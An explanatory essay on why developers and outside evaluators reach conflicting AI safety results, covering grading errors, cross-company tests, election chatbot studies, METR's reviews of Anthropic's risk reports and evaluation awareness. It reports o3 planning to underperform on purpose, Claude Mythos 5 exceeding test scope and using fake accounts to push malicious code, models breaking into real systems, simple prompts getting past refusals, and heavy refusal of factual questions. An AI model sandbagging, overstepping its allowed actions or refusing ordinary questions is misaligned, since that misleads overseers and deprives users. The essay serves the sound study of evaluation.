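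The scaffold and budget matter too. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, and added a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 cost more per token. A developer testing a rival's model has less reason to look for the best set-up for that model, so GPT-6 Astra's 21% would be more convincing if OpenAI or the maintainers reproduced it.

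The set of projects tested can also change a score slightly. 新智元 reported that the maintainers first gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240.

Other tests of real work do not settle which company's model is better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65% on the grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then found that neither of the newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Partial credit can produce a high average even when no piece of work is good enough to accept, so the 65% is not comparable with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

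## Safety results that conflict between developers and outsiders

Unlike FrontierMath, many safety tests have no answer key, because people can disagree about which response is right. In one OpenAI test, models had instructions to speak only in poems, and a user described what sounded like a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. The scoring rule counted this as a failure, although OpenAI considered it the right response.

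Safety tests often produce long, open-ended answers, so evaluators usually have another language model grade them. Grading errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share h of prompts, and the grader catches a share d of these but wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers. The test will then report

reported rate = hd + (1 − h)f

Two models might each answer 2% of prompts harmfully, and a grader might catch 90% of those answers. If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of the first model's safe answers and 3% of the second's, the reported rates of harmful answers are 2.8% and 4.7%. The second model looks much worse only because its safe answers are harder to grade correctly.

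A low rate of harmful answers can also reflect a lack of ability. When OpenAI translated harmful requests into languages such as Guaraní, Claude models sometimes did not comply, apparently because they had not understood the request. Weak elicitation has a similar effect. It makes a model look less able, so in a test for dangerous abilities the model looks safer.

The tested version may also lack safeguards that the public product has, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Testing without these safeguards shows what the model would do if they failed, but the results are a worse guide to what users will encounter. A developer and an outsider can therefore report very different rates of harm and both be right.

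### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and its non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It did not aim for an exact comparison, because it knew its own models much better.

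Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings broadly agreed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. According to VentureBeat, both companies also found GPT-4.1 more susceptible to misuse than the reasoning models.

In OpenAI's tests, o4-mini was one of the models that best resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But it was among the models more likely to help with misuse in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. These results may be compatible, because a model can resist jailbreaks and still comply with harmful requests made in other ways. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found real weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and pointed to improvements in the newer GPT-5.

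#### Grading errors in the jailbreak test

OpenAI's main jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or asking how people had done something "in the past". The score depended on the most harmful tenth of the attempts, as judged by an automatic grader. This made the score very sensitive to grading errors, because a safe answer that the grader wrongly marks as harmful is likely to end up in that tenth. If the measure used the worst 120 of all 1,200 attempts, 36 such errors would lower a perfectly safe model's score by 30 points.

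The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away babies, weak old people and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's explanation of how to screen tenants lawfully.

OpenAI's correction favored a competitor, which makes it more believable. But reviewing only failures can't reveal harmful answers that the grader passed, so the true rates for all the models remain uncertain.

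#### Refusals and wrong answers

The OpenAI and Claude models differed most in how often they declined to answer. OpenAI asked short factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests, while OpenAI's models nearly always attempted an answer and made more errors. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

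Whether refusing to answer makes a model safer depends on how safety is measured. The table uses OpenAI's figures for questions about music and entertainment, on the assumption that the refusal and accuracy rates cover the same questions.

| Per 100 questions | Refused | Right | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 62 | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 5 | 14 | 75% |

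Sonnet 4 gave fewer wrong answers in total, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. OpenAI interpreted the Claude models' refusals as showing that they were aware of their uncertainty, but said the refusals made them less useful. It also suggested that models trained to use web search may do worse without it. With search turned on, the test became almost trivial, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

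#### Tests built around one company's models

OpenAI designed many of its tests to expose weaknesses in its own models. For a test of conflicting instructions, people searched for conversations that made particular models misbehave, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to other models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3. OpenAI said it had expected this because the conversations were not aimed at Claude's weaknesses. The same selection effect appears when auditors remove faulty questions only from those that one model failed.

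Matching the test conditions could also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In another test, a model acting as a mathematics tutor had to avoid giving students the answer. OpenAI's models can receive a separate message from an app's developer, which helps them follow their instructions. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left this message out of the main comparison. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the matched test understated how well these models would do in a real tutoring app.

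OpenAI tested for scheming, including breaking promises and hiding misconduct, by running each model 100 times in each of 13 artificial situations. It had developed almost all of these situations using its own smaller reasoning models, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest scheming rates overall.

These averages can hide important differences between situations. A model would average 7.7% if it schemed in every run of one situation and never in the others, or if it schemed in 7.7% of runs in every situation. OpenAI therefore also reported how many situations had rates of zero, below 5% and below 50%. A situation with no scheming in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

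#### Later tests across companies

Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the special access soon after the exercise in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said the revocation was unrelated to the exercise.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers in experimental scenarios. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but the rival developers did not test Anthropic's models in return.

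METR, a research group that evaluates AI risks, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally. When one outside group assesses all four companies, rivals don't choose each other's tests, but the group still needs the companies' cooperation.

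### The test of chatbots on voting questions

Outsiders can test a public product without the developer's permission, but they may still disagree with the developer about what they tested. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR in November 2026, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the US midterm elections. The story drew on a study that the Dewey Square Group carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

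Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

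Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the company's developer interface (API). This concern is reasonable, since software that connects through an API may not include the default instructions that Claude has on its website, and instructions to check a current source could help with questions about voting deadlines.

The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. If that comparison was sound, the choice of interface does not explain the result. But the comparison was internal, so readers can't check how many questions it covered or whether it could have detected a moderate difference. Asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing every answer would settle whether the interface matters. Even if the website had halved Claude's error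 rate, about one answer in six would still have been wrong, a higher rate than ChatGPT's.

#### Recommending candidates

NPR also tested five chatbots, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. When NPR asked again and said the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative, or 8 of the 15 combinations of chatbot and voter.

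OpenAI responded that the test deliberately tried to elicit a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. That is a good reason not to treat 8 in 15 as the rate at which voters get recommendations, but it doesn't change the finding that a few simple prompts could overcome the refusals. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, so Anthropic and the testers also disagreed about what counts as a recommendation.

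Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined ordinary use by analyzing 250,000 conversations from one week. It found that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, or at most about 25 in the sample. That figure does not include questions about deadlines or polling places. About 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and Anthropic expected the share to rise as the election approached.

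### What insiders and outsiders can see

No outsider could have produced those usage figures without Anthropic's data. Developers can also examine training data, read a model's full reasoning, test versions without safeguards and spend months investigating a strange result. Outsiders usually have less time and fewer records, but they can try methods the developer hasn't considered, and they have less to gain from a favorable result.

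Developers and outside groups both have conflicting incentives. A developer that finds a serious problem may have to delay a profitable release, but it also has reason to find the problem before customers do. An outside group may attract more attention with an alarming finding than with a reassuring one, but if it depends on the developer for access, it may hesitate to publish criticism that could end the relationship.

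An outsider can help even a well-informed developer find incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from the company's cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic noticed only while gathering material for METR that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

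Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No outside group could run a search on that scale without the company's help.

Finding all four known incidents is a weak check on the method, because a search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the behavior of other Claude models, so it may have missed problems that a different reviewer would have found.

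### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company made its case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The argument combined several claims:

- The models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic had failed to detect was very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from misalignment.

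METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

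Their reasons matter because each reason has different implications for future models. As a simplified example, suppose catastrophic harm requires a model to be misaligned, capable of causing the harm and able to get past the safeguards. The numbers below are invented.

| | Chance of misalignment | Chance it is capable enough | Chance the safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A, current model | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
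| Evaluator B, current model | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Evaluator A, more capable model | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Evaluator B, more capable model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Both evaluators consider the current model's risk low, but B's estimate of the next model's risk is 50 times A's. Reporting only their agreement would hide this difference. A company that followed A could continue as before, while one that followed B would need better safeguards before increasing its models' capabilities.

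#### Unpublished evidence

METR based its judgment of Anthropic's safeguards partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version could have reasoned correctly and still trusted the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process. The critical findings are some evidence that these terms did not stop METR from disagreeing. But if Anthropic had used its veto, readers would not have seen the review.

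METR received much more access for its next reviews. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer and an outsider can therefore agree about the present danger but disagree about whether further precautions are due.

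METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might have disagreed.

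In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this claim. That does not mean METR found the risk to be high, although a headline about "conflicting results" could give that impression.

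### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can mislead both developers and outsiders, because both usually have to put a model in an artificial situation to see how it behaves. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common than the company believed. METR raised a similar concern in its earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

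Models sometimes mention the test in their reasoning. In one of OpenAI's scheming scenarios, o3 read in a prompt that its capabilities were being tested, and was led to believe that it would lose some of them if it scored high. In its reasoning, o3 planned to answer some questions wrongly so that it would not score above 50%. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have underestimated its ability.

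In safety tests, the effect can make a model look better behaved than it is. The rate of misbehavior that a test measures is

measured rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂

where a is the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, r₁ is its rate of misbehavior in those runs and r₂ is the rate in the others. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognize a test but do so 5% of the time when they don't. If the older model recognizes half of its tests, its measured rate is 2.5%. If the newer one recognizes 90%, its rate is 0.5%. The newer model appears five times safer, although it would behave no better in a situation it took to be real.

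#### Claude Mythos 5 and its successors

Anthropic and AISI disagreed over this explanation in October 2026. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in which the model had internet access and lacked the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

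Both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognized that they were being evaluated. Either would reduce violations, so the behavior alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

It would help to look only at runs in which a newer model shows no sign of recognizing the test, but this takes many runs. The misbehavior rate for Mythos 5 was 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. Suppose a newer model recognized the test in 39 of 43 runs. If it misbehaved 21% of the time in the other four, there would be about a 39% chance of seeing no misbehavior in them. A model may also recognize a test without writing this down, so some runs that look unaffected may not be.

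Evaluators can instead make tests more realistic, or compare test results with records of ordinary use. Developers have a clear advantage with the second method because they hold most of those records. But serious misbehavior may be rare in ordinary use, and a model may have different opportunities to misbehave there than it had in the test.

#### Mistaking reality for a test

Evaluation awareness can also cause harm when a model wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

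A model that believes it is in a harmless simulation may act more dangerously than it would with a real user. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test result too alarming or too reassuring, depending on what the model thinks the evaluator wants and whether it believes its actions have consequences.

### Proposals for standard outside testing

After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI recommended more standard software for running safety tests and saw a particular role for independent evaluators such as AISI and CAISI. Shared software would remove some differences in setup, as it does in capability tests. It would also let outsiders spend less of their limited time getting the tests to run.

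One such tool is Bloom, which Anthropic researchers released as open-source software. It takes a description of a behavior, generates scenarios that might provoke it, and measures how often and how severely it occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) published results for four behaviors in 16 models. They found that the tool's scores correlated strongly with people's judgments and that it could distinguish ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones.

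These are useful checks on the grader, but models made misaligned on purpose may be easier to catch than a model that misbehaves rarely or recognizes the test. Any flaw in a standard tool also affects everyone who uses it, so independent groups would still need some tests of their own.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic objection that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that it is premature to ask outsiders to "verify" or "audit" safety when nobody has agreed what evidence would be sufficient. Publishing the evidence would let more researchers argue about it and develop standards for judging it.

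This is a strong objection to a simple pass-or-fail certificate, which would suggest more certainty than the tests can provide, but a weaker one to outside testing itself. Even without a settled standard, METR has identified gaps in Anthropic's arguments, and its request for transcripts led to the discovery of an incident.

Giving outsiders wider access to unrestricted models and internal systems also adds security risks, and their reviews require expertise that few people have. Anthropic gave access to six METR staff. Teams of that size at all four companies in METR's pilot assessment would require about two dozen people, who would have to keep up with each new model. Smaller developers might struggle to support such reviews.

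Confidentiality is harder to resolve because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is progressing may also help its competitors. Giving an outside group full access and letting it publish its conclusions partly solves this, but readers then have to trust the group's judgment instead of the company's. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers how much of a conclusion they have to take on trust. A second outside group with the same access could check the first group's judgment without making the evidence public.
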